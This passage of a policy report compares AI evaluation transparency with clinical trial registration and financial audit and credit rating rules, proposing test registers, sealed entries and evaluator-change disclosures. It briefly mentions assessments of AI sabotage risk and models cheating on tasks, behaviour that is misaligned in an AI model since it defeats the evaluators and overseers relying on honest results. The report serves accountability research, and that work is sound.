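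### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but it doesn't require outside testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code that labs can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further.

Signatories to the code's safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff. A lab can skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty.

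Before putting a model on the EU market, the lab sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The report includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or explains why no outsiders evaluated the model. The public may get only a summary. Because the report is due when a model goes to market, a model the lab shelves before then may never appear in one.

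California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require outside evaluation either. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved, but a lab could comply by reporting that it had used none.

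The law is stricter about redactions. A lab may remove information from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the nature of and reason for the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This resembles METR's redaction statement, except that the lab writes the description itself and nobody outside has to check it. The rule covers only the lab's own documents, not an evaluator's report.

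SB 53 covers some models that never reach the public. Large developers must, normally every three months, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. If a lab doesn't release a dangerous model but lets its staff use it, state officials should hear about the risk, although the public won't see the summary.

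## What clinical trial registration requires and how it would apply

California's officials will receive risk summaries that the public can't read. Similarly, for decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the US, held the results of many trials that doctors never saw. Journals and lawmakers responded by requiring researchers to register trials publicly, and their rules are the closest existing model for a public list of AI tests.

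### What doctors read and what the regulator knew

A drug company must tell the FDA in advance about every trial it intends to use in an application for approval, including exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. It later reports the results using those methods and hands over the raw data, so it can't show the FDA only its successes. Doctors, however, mostly relied on medical journals for trial results.

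Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
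| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files.

The journal articles also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Across all 74 trials, the FDA's data show that patients on the drug did better than those on a placebo by 0.31 standard deviations. The journal articles put the benefit at 0.41, about a third higher. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data give 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the gap came from leaving out unpublished trials and 0.04 from the way the articles reported the published ones. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the main measure chosen in advance had shown no significant benefit, and the articles highlighted a different result. Nine of the 11 left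 out the original main result.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Their sample also covers only FDA-approved drugs, so it doesn't show what happened to the trials of drugs that companies abandoned.

Arena is now in roughly the FDA's position, since it knows about every private test and its readers don't. Publishing the number of variants tested would address the missing tests, but it wouldn't stop a lab from changing its main measure after seeing the results. If a new model is no better than the old one, and each of 20 independent benchmarks has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, the lab has a 64% chance of finding at least one improvement to announce.

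### From a journal rule to a federal one

A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, but many sponsors (the companies and institutions responsible for trials) didn't comply. Pressure grew after several scandals. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) cites a $2.5 million lawsuit that GlaxoSmithKline settled in 2004 over its suppression of results showing that the antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

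Medical journals acted before Congress did. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* recounts that, from 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required its member journals to publish only trials that had been registered before the first patient enrolled. The editors had no legal power over drug companies, but researchers needed to publish in their journals.

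A federal law followed in 2007, and a detailed rule, available in the eCFR (the US government's online collection of regulations), took effect in January 2017. The rule covers most US-linked trials of drugs and medical devices. It excludes the earliest trials, namely phase 1 drug trials, which mainly check safety in a few people, and feasibility studies of devices.

The sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, which is looser than the journals' condition. The entry describes the treatment, the trial's design, the number of patient groups, the planned enrolment and the expected completion date. It must also list any other names the sponsor has publicly used for the treatment, which would be just as useful for models with code names. If the trial stops early, the sponsor must give the reason.

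Each main measure needs a name, a method of calculation and a time at which it will be assessed. "Improvement in depression" would be too vague, because the sponsor could later choose among several scales and dates. "Average change on a named depression scale after eight weeks" gives the sponsor much less choice.

Results are due a year after the primary completion date, which is broadly when researchers collect the last data for the main measure. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) points out that this duty applies even if the results are bad or the product never reaches the market.

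If a sponsor misses the deadline, the FDA can send a preliminary notice and then a formal one. A sponsor that doesn't correct the problem within 30 days of the formal notice risks a fine of up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*. Over a year, the fine could total more than $3.6 million.

### Delayed disclosure for unapproved products

A company developing a new drug may not want rivals to see its trial results before it can sell the drug. If the FDA hasn't approved the product for any use, the sponsor can delay submitting results by certifying that it is still developing the product and may seek approval. The results are then due 30 days after approval or, if the sponsor withdraws its application and doesn't resubmit it for 210 days, 30 days after that period ends.

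The results are also due within two years of the date of the certificate, so a company can't keep a failed drug's results secret by never launching the drug. The sponsor has to file the certificate before the normal one-year deadline, so the results come out at most three years after the trial's primary completion date, unless the sponsor gets an extension for good cause.

For AI evaluations, the most useful feature of trial registration is a disclosure deadline that applies even if the product is never released. Several of the rules described in earlier sections lack one. The ARC Prize Foundation's 30-day period starts when the lab releases the model, and under OpenAI's stricter contract terms, results from a shelved model can stay confidential indefinitely. A comparable AI rule might require disclosure within 90 days of the test's end, or 180 if the lab certifies that it is still preparing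 a release. Models the lab abandons would get no extension.

For medical devices, the rule delays publication of the registration entry too. When a trial studies a device that the FDA has not yet approved or cleared, the government receives the entry at the normal time but publishes it only once the device is approved or cleared, within 30 days. The company can ask for earlier publication. This closely resembles a sealed entry for an unreleased model, but the rule sets no date for publishing the entry if the device is never approved or cleared. The deadline for results still applies.

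The government publishes drug trial registrations within 30 days of receiving them, often years before the drug could go on sale. Drug companies have tolerated this, which weakens any claim that AI labs couldn't tolerate a public list. But a patent protects a drug even after rivals know about it, and labs depend more on secrecy to protect their training methods and launch plans. The rule for medical devices, which can delay publication, is therefore the better model, provided that every entry is eventually published.

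### Did registration change what researchers reported?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

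The fall is too large to be due to chance. Kaplan and Irvin also looked for signs that researchers could no longer choose a flattering measure afterwards. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a heart-related measure other than the main one improved significantly, so the researchers could have announced a success if nobody had known the main measure.

That fits the theory well, but other things changed at the same time. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Registration coincided exactly with the later period, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of these other changes. Kaplan and Irvin say that they can't establish a cause.

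Funding for 18 of the study's 25 later trials began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public, so those researchers must have registered after their trials were under way. Registration could have stopped them from switching measures at the end, but it can't explain any difference in how they originally designed the trials. The study is reasonable evidence that registration reduces false successes, but it doesn't show that registration accounts for the whole drop from 57% to 8%.

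A register also does little if nobody compares its entries with the published results. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each article with the plan filed before the trial began. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main measures and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new measures, an average of more than five per trial.

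Researchers may have a good reason to change a measure, so Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the article disclosed it. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had at least one undisclosed discrepancy, and the team sent the journal a letter about each of those trials. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the articles broke.

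Nobody could have found these changes without the earlier plans. But checking a single trial took one to seven hours, because the team had to match free text in the plan with free text in the article. AI tests produce results in a fixed format, so a program could compare them with the register entry if the register's fields were precise enough.

### Compliance and fines

Many trial results go unreported even though the law allows large fines. A 2020 study in *The Lancet* by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US rules, sponsors had reported results on time for 41% and at all for 64%. In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had sent reminders on 30 March to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

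These figures don't establish a trend. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA didn't disclose the period it examined or the mix of drug and device trials. Late reporting is common in Europe too. According to Pkhakadze's *Key Finding* (2026), sponsors there post only 48% of results by the legal deadline, and the EU's medicines agency is introducing new enforcement measures.

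Academic researchers miss deadlines too. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, some of which the federal law did not cover. Researchers had registered 64% of the trials in advance and posted results in the register for 46%. They had reported results somewhere within five years for 81%, often in a journal, where a reader would have to search for them.

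Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. But Wicks and Clissold (2026) write in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* that, in their experience as lawyers, most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or confusion about who is responsible, and that sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. They count 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA's own list of formal notices, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, shows no fine for any of the eight.

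The FDA seems to be paying more attention. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices after an earlier petition from campaigners, but refused to commit to fines. Researchers at Oxford fill some of the gap in enforcement. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* ranks sponsors and adds up the fines the government could have collected. Its founders' view goes back at least to *How to Get All Trials Reported* (Goldacre, 2015), which called for public audits and for holding individuals to account.

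Most of these problems arise because the sponsor has the results and someone else has to press it to report them. Outside AI evaluators such as Arena, which collects the votes, and METR, which runs its own tasks, have the results before the lab does. An evaluator whose terms required disclosure could therefore publish on the due date without waiting for the lab or relying on a regulator to send reminders.

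### A specimen entry

Researchers have proposed registration for machine learning studies. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), by van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, lists questions for scientists to answer before they begin a study of language technology. Hofman and colleagues proposed a short template for predictive models in 2023 and tested it with machine learning researchers. Both proposals are meant for scientists writing papers, not companies selling products, and neither would provide a count of the tests that a lab abandons.

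The strongest proposal for public rankings is still the one in the 2025 audit of Chatbot Arena, which would have the site publish every private variant's score and allow no withdrawals. Arena objects that nobody can check these models. Another objection applies to any kind of advance registration, because developers explore as they work and a registered plan may be obsolete within days. That is a good reason not to require registration for a lab's internal experiments, but a weaker reason to exempt tests in which the lab asks an outsider for a score that it may advertise.

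The audit's proposal would reveal the missing tests but wouldn't make labs choose their main measure in advance. A registration entry can do both. The example below is for an imaginary lab that wants to test five model variants on a voting site.

| Field | Specimen entry | Closest field for a clinical trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and time | 2027-0143, filed 4 January 2027, before the first vote | Registration number and date |
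| Lab | Example Lab; head of evaluations responsible | Sponsor and responsible party |
| Code names | amber-1 to amber-5 | Other names of the treatment |
| Model fingerprint | One hash per variant, covering the weights, system prompt, safeguards, effort setting and routing rules | Description of the treatment |
| Number of variants | Five, plus four that the lab tested for the same product since October 2026 | Number of groups |
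| Test and version | Main text ranking, under the rules of 30 April 2026 | Design of the trial |
| Harness | The site's own chat page, without web search or other tools | Dosage and form |
| Main measure | Score of the released variant, using only votes cast after release, with its 95% interval | Primary outcome |
| Other measures | Score on coding questions | Secondary outcomes |
| Stopping rule | 1,000 private votes per variant, then 4,000 after release; any early stop needs a stated reason | Planned enrolment; reason for stopping |
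| Disclosure | Lab's name and number of variants at release; all scores, with both, by 90 days after the last private vote | Deadline for results |

Each field prevents a particular way of misleading people. The fingerprint ties the entry to one exact model, although if the model is secret, the public has to trust the lab's hash, as with any identifier the lab assigns. The count of earlier variants stops a lab from testing four weak versions under one entry and then filing a new entry for the good one. The main measure excludes the private votes, so the luck that helped the winner in those votes doesn't affect its published score.

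The stopping rule needs as much care as the measure. A lab that can watch its results and withdraw at any time can stop when they look good. If two models are equally good and the lab checks for a significant difference at five evenly spaced times, stopping at the first one it finds, it will find a false difference about 14% of the time, rather than the 5% expected from a single test. With ten checks, the figure is about 19%. Fixing the number of votes in advance removes this problem and also sets the precision. For example, 4,000 votes give a margin of about 11 points.

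For a fixed test, the entry would state the number of questions and runs instead of the number of votes, and whether the published score is the average across runs or the best one. An entry for a safety test would also need the details listed in the STREAM standard and the score that would trigger stronger safeguards. Recording that threshold beforehand would prevent the lab from raising it after a worrying result.

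### How to seal an entry until release

A lab can keep its plan private when it registers and still prove later what the plan was. It writes the full entry, adds a long random number, and computes a hash of the two together. The register publishes the hash and the date. When the lab later reveals the entry and the random number, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the entry is unchanged. The random number prevents a rival from filling in the form with likely answers and checking whether the hash matches.

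In the specimen, the public would see the following.

1. On 4 January the register shows the number 2027-0143, the hash, the name of the evaluator and the kind of test. It doesn't show the lab, the code names or the number of variants.
2. The private test ends on 29 January. The register adds that date and a disclosure deadline of 29 April.
3. If the lab releases amber-3 on 10 March, the evaluator prints the number of variants beside the new model's first score, and the register reveals the lab's name.
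4. On 29 April the register opens the whole entry and all five scores. It does so even if the lab has released nothing.

The register has to number every entry and hold a readable copy, so that it can open all of them without the lab's help. A hash proves that a text existed on a certain day, but not that it was the only one. Otherwise, a lab could seal ten entries, each with a different main measure, and open only the one that matched its best result.

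Someone has to keep those copies secret in the meantime. The evaluator could do it, since it already needs to know which lab it is dealing with, but it may also be selling tests to that lab. The National Library of Medicine, a government body that neither makes drugs nor publishes the journals, runs the trial register. An AI register would be more credible if a similarly independent body ran it, such as a university or a standards agency. The evaluator would automatically send that body an entry whenever a lab submitted a model.

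### Where the comparison is weaker

US law allows clinical trials to register up to 21 days after the first patient enrolls. A trial can take years, but an AI test can take a few hours, so the same deadline would let a lab see a model's score before deciding whether to register. Labs should instead register before testing starts, just as medical journals require trials to register before the first patient enrolls. This needn't slow anyone down, because labs already give evaluators most of the required information when they submit a model.

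Registration is also more necessary when tests are cheap, because a lab can afford to run many and publish only some of the results. Each heart trial in Kaplan and Irvin's sample cost more than $500,000 a year, which discourages a sponsor from running 27 and publishing one. Running Humanity's Last Exam on Fable 5 cost about $2,200.

An AI lab can run a public benchmark on its own computers as often as it likes and register the test only once it knows the result. A drug company can't easily rehearse a trial this way, because a secret trial would need patients and would usually fall under the same law as the official one.

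Suppose a lab tries 27 variants that are equally good overall, on 1,000 questions that each gets about half right. The chance error in each score is 1.6 points, so if the variants' errors are independent, the best one will typically lead the average by about 3.2 points. If the lab then registers that variant and has an evaluator repeat the same questions, the registered score will still be too high, because the variant happens to suit those questions and most of its lead will reappear.

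Rehearsal does much less harm on a voting site, because however the lab chooses its variant, the votes cast after registration will come from new visitors with new questions. The same is true of a benchmark whose questions the lab has never seen. Advance registration is therefore most useful for voting sites, hidden tests and safety evaluations. For public benchmarks, it adds little beyond a clear description of the method, and readers would learn more from a new set of questions.

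People who join a clinical trial accept some danger so that others can learn from the result. A company that hides the result breaks that bargain, and later patients may take a drug that doesn't work. Visitors to Arena volunteer a few minutes of their time. That creates some obligation to use their votes honestly, but it's hard to argue that it justifies fines of $10,000 a day. For an ordinary ranking, the penalty could just be an "unregistered" label beside the score.

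The medical argument for registration applies better to safety tests, where people who never agreed to take part could be harmed. But labs mostly volunteer for those tests, and publishing the details can be dangerous, so the public entry should be no longer than the record proposed earlier for shelved models.

### Who could make labs register

Journals could insist on registration because researchers need publications, and the FDA has power over companies because they need its approval. No single body has comparable power over AI labs, which announce most scores in their own blog posts without needing a journal's permission.

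Evaluators come closest to the journal editors' position, because a lab that wants a place on a well-known ranking has to accept the ranking's terms. But an evaluator that acts alone may lose business to one with looser requirements, particularly if labs are among its paying customers. The journal editors avoided this problem by requiring registration jointly, so a company couldn't escape the requirement by sending its paper to another member journal. Arena, Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Scale AI could also adopt a joint rule, with little risk of lost business for each of them. The AI Evaluator Forum, which produced AEF-1, would be a natural place to draft it.

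Large buyers could give labs a commercial reason to register without any new law. When choosing a model, a government department or a bank could ignore scores that have no registration number. Buyers should also ask how many tests the lab has registered in total, or a lab could satisfy them by citing a single favourable one.

Governments have more direct ways to get safety tests registered. The EU's AI Office already receives reports from labs that sign its code of practice, and could ask them to list the registration number of every outside test, including those that produced no report. California could ask for the same list in the summaries that large developers send to its Office of Emergency Services. Neither step would force a lab to invite an outside evaluator, but each would make it harder for a lab to leave the result of an outside test unreported.

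## What financial audit and credit rating rules require and how they would apply

A public register would show that a lab had arranged a test, but not whether it had replaced an evaluator whose findings it disliked or refused to hand over important evidence. Financial regulators have dealt with both problems for decades. Auditors check what a company says about its own finances, much as METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Credit rating agencies publish their own opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, which is closer to a public ranking. In both trades, the company under examination usually chooses and pays the examiner.

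### Reporting a change of auditor

A company whose auditor objects to its accounts can look for another auditor that is more likely to approve them, a practice called opinion shopping. The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in its annual report that it had amended its rules on changes of auditor to address the practice (SEC, 1988). It then required companies to report a change of auditor sooner.

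A company now has four business days to report a change of auditor publicly, under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, says there are no exceptions. Item 304 of Regulation S-K lists what the filing must contain. The left column below follows a summary by Thomson Reuters (2015), and the right column gives a counterpart for a lab that stops working with an evaluator.

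| What a US company reports | What a lab could report |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or lost the job, and when | Whether the lab or the evaluator ended the work, and when |
| Any adverse, qualified or withheld opinion in the past two years | Any result in the past two years that crossed a danger threshold or was inconclusive |
| Disagreements over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit | Disagreements over method, access or the wording of a report |
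| Certain warnings from the auditor, for example that it can't rely on management's statements | Warnings that the lab's information was incomplete or wrong |
| Advice the new auditor gave beforehand about its likely opinion or a disputed matter | Any early indication from the new evaluator of its likely result |
| A letter in which the former auditor agrees or disagrees with the filing | A letter from the former evaluator |

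The former auditor's letter is the main check on the filing's accuracy, and companies typically show the auditor a draft so that the letter won't publicly contradict it. Under SEC staff guidance, a company should disclose if the auditor declines to write a letter. The disclosure rules cover an auditor's warning even if it was only oral. But the company doesn't have to explain why it changed auditors, and Thomson Reuters notes that companies frequently omit the reason.

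Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at each task and finds that the model crosses the lab's threshold for cyberattacks. The lab thinks one attempt is more realistic and hires another evaluator, which agrees, allows one attempt and reports a score below the threshold. The lab may be right about the method, but people who read only the second report won't know there was a dispute.

The US rule covers earlier advice only from the auditor the company eventually hires, a gap that would matter even more for AI. If three in ten auditors would approve a doubtful set of accounts, a company that consults five has an 83% chance of finding at least one that will. It then has to disclose only its conversation with the auditor it hires. A rule for labs should cover every evaluator that gave an indication of its result.

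Evaluators would also need the right to write the letter, and the terms in the excerpts from OpenAI's 2025 contract wouldn't give them that right. Most changes of evaluator will have ordinary explanations, such as cost or a shortage of staff, and a letter confirming that there was no dispute would protect the lab from suspicion.

### What the company signs before and after an audit

Outside the United States, most countries use some form of the International Standards on Auditing (ISA). Under ISA 210, the auditor and the company agree on terms in writing before work starts, normally in an engagement letter. Management accepts responsibility for the accounts and promises to give the auditor all relevant information, anything else the auditor asks for, and unrestricted access to staff who may have evidence.

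If a company insists beforehand on limiting the audit so severely that the auditor expects to be unable to give an opinion, the auditor must turn down the job unless the law requires the auditor to accept. Under a similar rule, an evaluator would refuse an offer of three days' access to an early checkpoint if the lab wanted a conclusion about the finished model.

An engagement letter for an AI test should state the model versions, the time and tools available, who decides on publication, and what kind of work the evaluator is doing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI labs, describes three kinds: checking the lab's own tests, applying the evaluator's own different methods, and adding expertise and staff to the lab's team. An evaluator that mainly supplies extra staff is helping with the lab's own assessment, so the lab shouldn't present the result as an independent check.

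At the end of an audit, management signs a second letter under ISA 580. In it, management confirms that it has provided the agreed information and access, and that the accounts reflect all transactions. The letter must be dated as close as practicable to the date of the auditor's report. The auditor needs this letter but can't rely on it alone. If management won't sign, or the auditor seriously doubts management's honesty, the auditor must decline to give an opinion.

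A lab's head of evaluations could sign a similar letter on release day. It would confirm that the released model is the one the evaluator tested, that the lab has listed every variant it sent to any outside evaluator in the past six months, and that it has disclosed any results that contradict the published result. The written confirmation that Arena collects for early listings covers only the first point.

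Such a letter would deter a lab less than it deters a company, because US law forbids a company's officers to mislead its auditor and labs have no comparable legal duty to evaluators. A lab that signed a false letter would mainly risk losing its place on a ranking or the evaluator's cooperation. Still, the lab would have to find out how many variants its teams had submitted, which the person announcing the score may not know.

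### When the auditor can't get the evidence

ISA 705 specifies what an auditor does if the accounts contain a significant error or the auditor can't obtain enough evidence. The auditor's response depends on whether the problem is "pervasive", which broadly means that it affects much of the accounts or something fundamental to understanding them.

| | Significant but limited problem | Pervasive problem |
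| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for this | Adverse opinion: the accounts are wrong |
| The auditor couldn't get evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for what it couldn't check | Disclaimer: no opinion |

If management blocks access after the audit has started, the auditor asks it to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for other evidence. If the evidence still missing could have a pervasive effect on the financial statements, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and lawful. Otherwise, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means stating that it cannot give one. The audit report gives the reason under a separate heading.

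If safety tests followed audit rules, a lab that provided the launch candidate but withheld its own results on one type of cyberattack would get a qualified report. A lab that provided only an early checkpoint, with refusals switched on, would get a disclaimer on what the released model can do. AI evaluators often disclose such limits in a methods section, where people who read only the headline will miss them. Putting "no conclusion" at the top of the report would make it harder for a lab to advertise the test as a pass.

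METR's redaction statements deal with a different problem, which is that the evaluator has seen evidence the public hasn't. Readers of an ordinary audit don't see the evidence either, but they accept the opinion partly because auditors follow common standards and regulators inspect their work. AI evaluators can't yet rely on common standards or regulatory inspections, so redaction weakens their reports more.

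EU Regulation 1060/2009 sets a similar rule for credit ratings. It requires a rating agency to state prominently whether it considers the available information satisfactory and how far it has verified what the borrower supplied (EUR-Lex, 2024). If poor data raises serious questions about whether the agency can give a credible rating, it must not issue one and must withdraw any existing rating. Organizations that rank AI models could apply the same rule to a model whose identity they can't establish.

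### Ratings that a borrower asks for but doesn't use

A borrower planning to sell a bond can ask several rating agencies how they would rate it and hire only the most generous. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies, calls this rating shopping in its *Guidelines on Disclosure Requirements for Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2022). ESMA warns that the practice can inflate ratings and make agencies less rigorous.

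EU Regulation 1060/2009 requires each credit rating agency to disclose, on its website and to ESMA, all borrowers and debt instruments submitted to it for an initial review or preliminary rating. The agency must disclose them even if the borrower never hires it for a final rating. Because the duty falls on the agency, the rule covers the unsuccessful approaches that the US audit rule misses.

Under ESMA's guidelines, agencies meet this duty by publishing a list on the first Wednesday of each month. Each entry gives the name of the borrower or instrument, its identification code if available, the type of debt and the date of the assessment, but doesn't have to include the preliminary rating. Entries stay on the list for five years.

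A similar list from Arena would show every variant submitted for a private test, with the lab's name and the date. Like ESMA's list, it could leave out the scores. Meta's tests in early 2025 would have accounted for 27 entries.

A credit rating agency may, for confidentiality, delay adding a review to its published list until 30 days after the end of the month in which another agency publishes a rating. In ESMA's example, an agency reviews an instrument on 15 March and a competitor rates it on 25 May. The first agency has until 30 June to add its review to the list it publishes in July. Someone who bought the instrument in May would learn of that review only after buying.

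The guidelines set no final date for a confidential entry if no other agency ever rates the bond. ESMA left this gap deliberately because it thought people might misinterpret an entry for a borrower with no public rating. AI evaluators shouldn't copy the gap, because it would hide the variants that labs abandon.

Under the guidelines, an agency has given a preliminary rating only if it uses its normal rating symbols, so an informal remark that a bond looks "quite strong" wouldn't count. An evaluator could exploit a similar definition by telling a lab that one variant beat another without giving a score. For AI tests, any indication of the result should count.

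Some agencies have no initial reviews or preliminary ratings to list. Capital Intelligence Ratings' *Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2026), for example, states that the agency currently provides neither. A similar statement from an AI evaluator would let readers distinguish one that runs no private tests from one that doesn't disclose them.

The EU regulation contains two other rules that would suit AI evaluators. An agency that discontinues a rating must promptly disclose this, with full reasons. An agency must also give the borrower at least a full working day's notice of a new rating so that the borrower can point out factual errors. The published rating must state whether the agency showed it to the borrower beforehand and amended it afterwards. A safety evaluator could include the same statement whenever a lab reviews its draft.

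### Does shopping happen, and does disclosure reduce it?

Early studies of opinion shopping found that companies received similar audit reports before and after changing auditors, which suggested that switching didn't help. But companies that switch may be in worse shape than those that stay. If 100 companies switch and 50 get an unfavourable report, but 70 would have got one from their old auditors, then switching helped 20 of them.

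In a 2000 study of British companies, *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Clive Lennox used a statistical model to estimate what audit report each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. He found that companies would have received unfavourable reports more often, and concluded that they do shop for opinions successfully. The finding depends on how well the model captures what auditors knew about each company, because nobody can observe the reports companies would have received otherwise.

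A more recent study looked at "going concern" opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. According to the American Accounting Association, the researchers treated keeping or switching auditors as evidence of shopping if the decision fitted a pattern of avoiding such warnings. Companies that shopped were more likely to have misstatements in their accounts. Shopping may have led them to weaker auditors, but troubled companies may also be more likely both to shop and to misreport.

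Mathias Kronlund's *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimates how much more or less generous each rating agency tends to be towards a particular company than other agencies are. New corporate bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that were generous to the issuer, especially if the bond had only one rating. Issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default later, though investors partly allowed for this by demanding higher interest.

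Competition can inflate ratings even without shopping. In a 2013 study of complex debt securities issued before the financial crisis, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that securities with top ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a top rating from only one. If shopping were the whole problem, a second top rating should have indicated lower risk. They also found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. A list of preliminary ratings wouldn't expose this, because each agency would be relaxing its own standards to keep the customer.

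There is much less evidence that disclosure reduces shopping, and the best argument that it does is theoretical. Sangiorgi and Spatt showed in a 2017 model that borrowers can publish ratings selectively when investors don't know which agencies they have contacted. If investors do know, they can treat a missing rating as a bad sign. Readers could do the same with missing scores if the number of variants a lab tested were public.

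The EU's experience suggests that the details of a disclosure rule matter. ESMA issued its guidelines because agencies had applied the regulation inconsistently. In the consultation beforehand, several respondents thought the cost of monitoring would be disproportionate to the benefit, and one pointed out that disclosure couldn't eliminate a practice that depends on borrowers, whom the rules don't cover. Most of the monitoring cost came from checking whether another agency had issued a rating. A register with fixed dates would avoid that cost.

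### A proposal for auditing AI labs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed attempt to bring audit practice to AI. AVERI, the institute that later took part in the double-blind pilot, led the paper. It defines a frontier AI audit as outsiders verifying a lab's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to information that isn't public. "Frontier" covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.

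They found that AI assessments at the end of 2025 fell well short of practice in other industries. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Labs sometimes didn't name the evaluators they had used, and they negotiated contracts individually and in secret. Assessments were usually one-off and focused on models, with little attention to how the company managed risk. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on labs for access and sometimes for money. METR had better access and a broader scope when it worked inside Anthropic in autumn 2026, but Anthropic's participation was still voluntary.

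Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the lab.

| Level | What the audit offers | Position in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the lab provides | The best existing practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
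| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the lab's word, and a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced labs |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and more direct checking than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the lab | Not yet feasible |

They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The levels would help with what accountants call the expectations gap, in which the public believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud but auditors promise much less. A newspaper could report that a model "passed an AAL-1 audit" without implying that anyone had ruled out deception.

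An audit below AAL-4 could miss tests that a lab deliberately concealed. Evaluators could expose hidden outside tests much more easily by publishing lists of the tests they have run, so auditors would need deep access mainly to find tests that the lab ran itself.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. The paper says that contributors don't necessarily endorse all its claims. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, agrees with the paper that technical standards for these tests don't yet exist.

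### Without settled rules or a legal duty

Accounting standards specify when a sale counts as income, so an auditor can say that a company's reported profit is wrong. No equivalent standard specifies how many attempts a model gets or how to treat cheating, so an auditor couldn't have said which of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was correct.

An AI auditor can still determine whether a lab followed the method it described, reported every run and released the model it tested. Reports of a change of evaluator and lists of private tests need even less agreement, because they contain only names, dates and events. These parts of financial regulation could therefore be adapted first.

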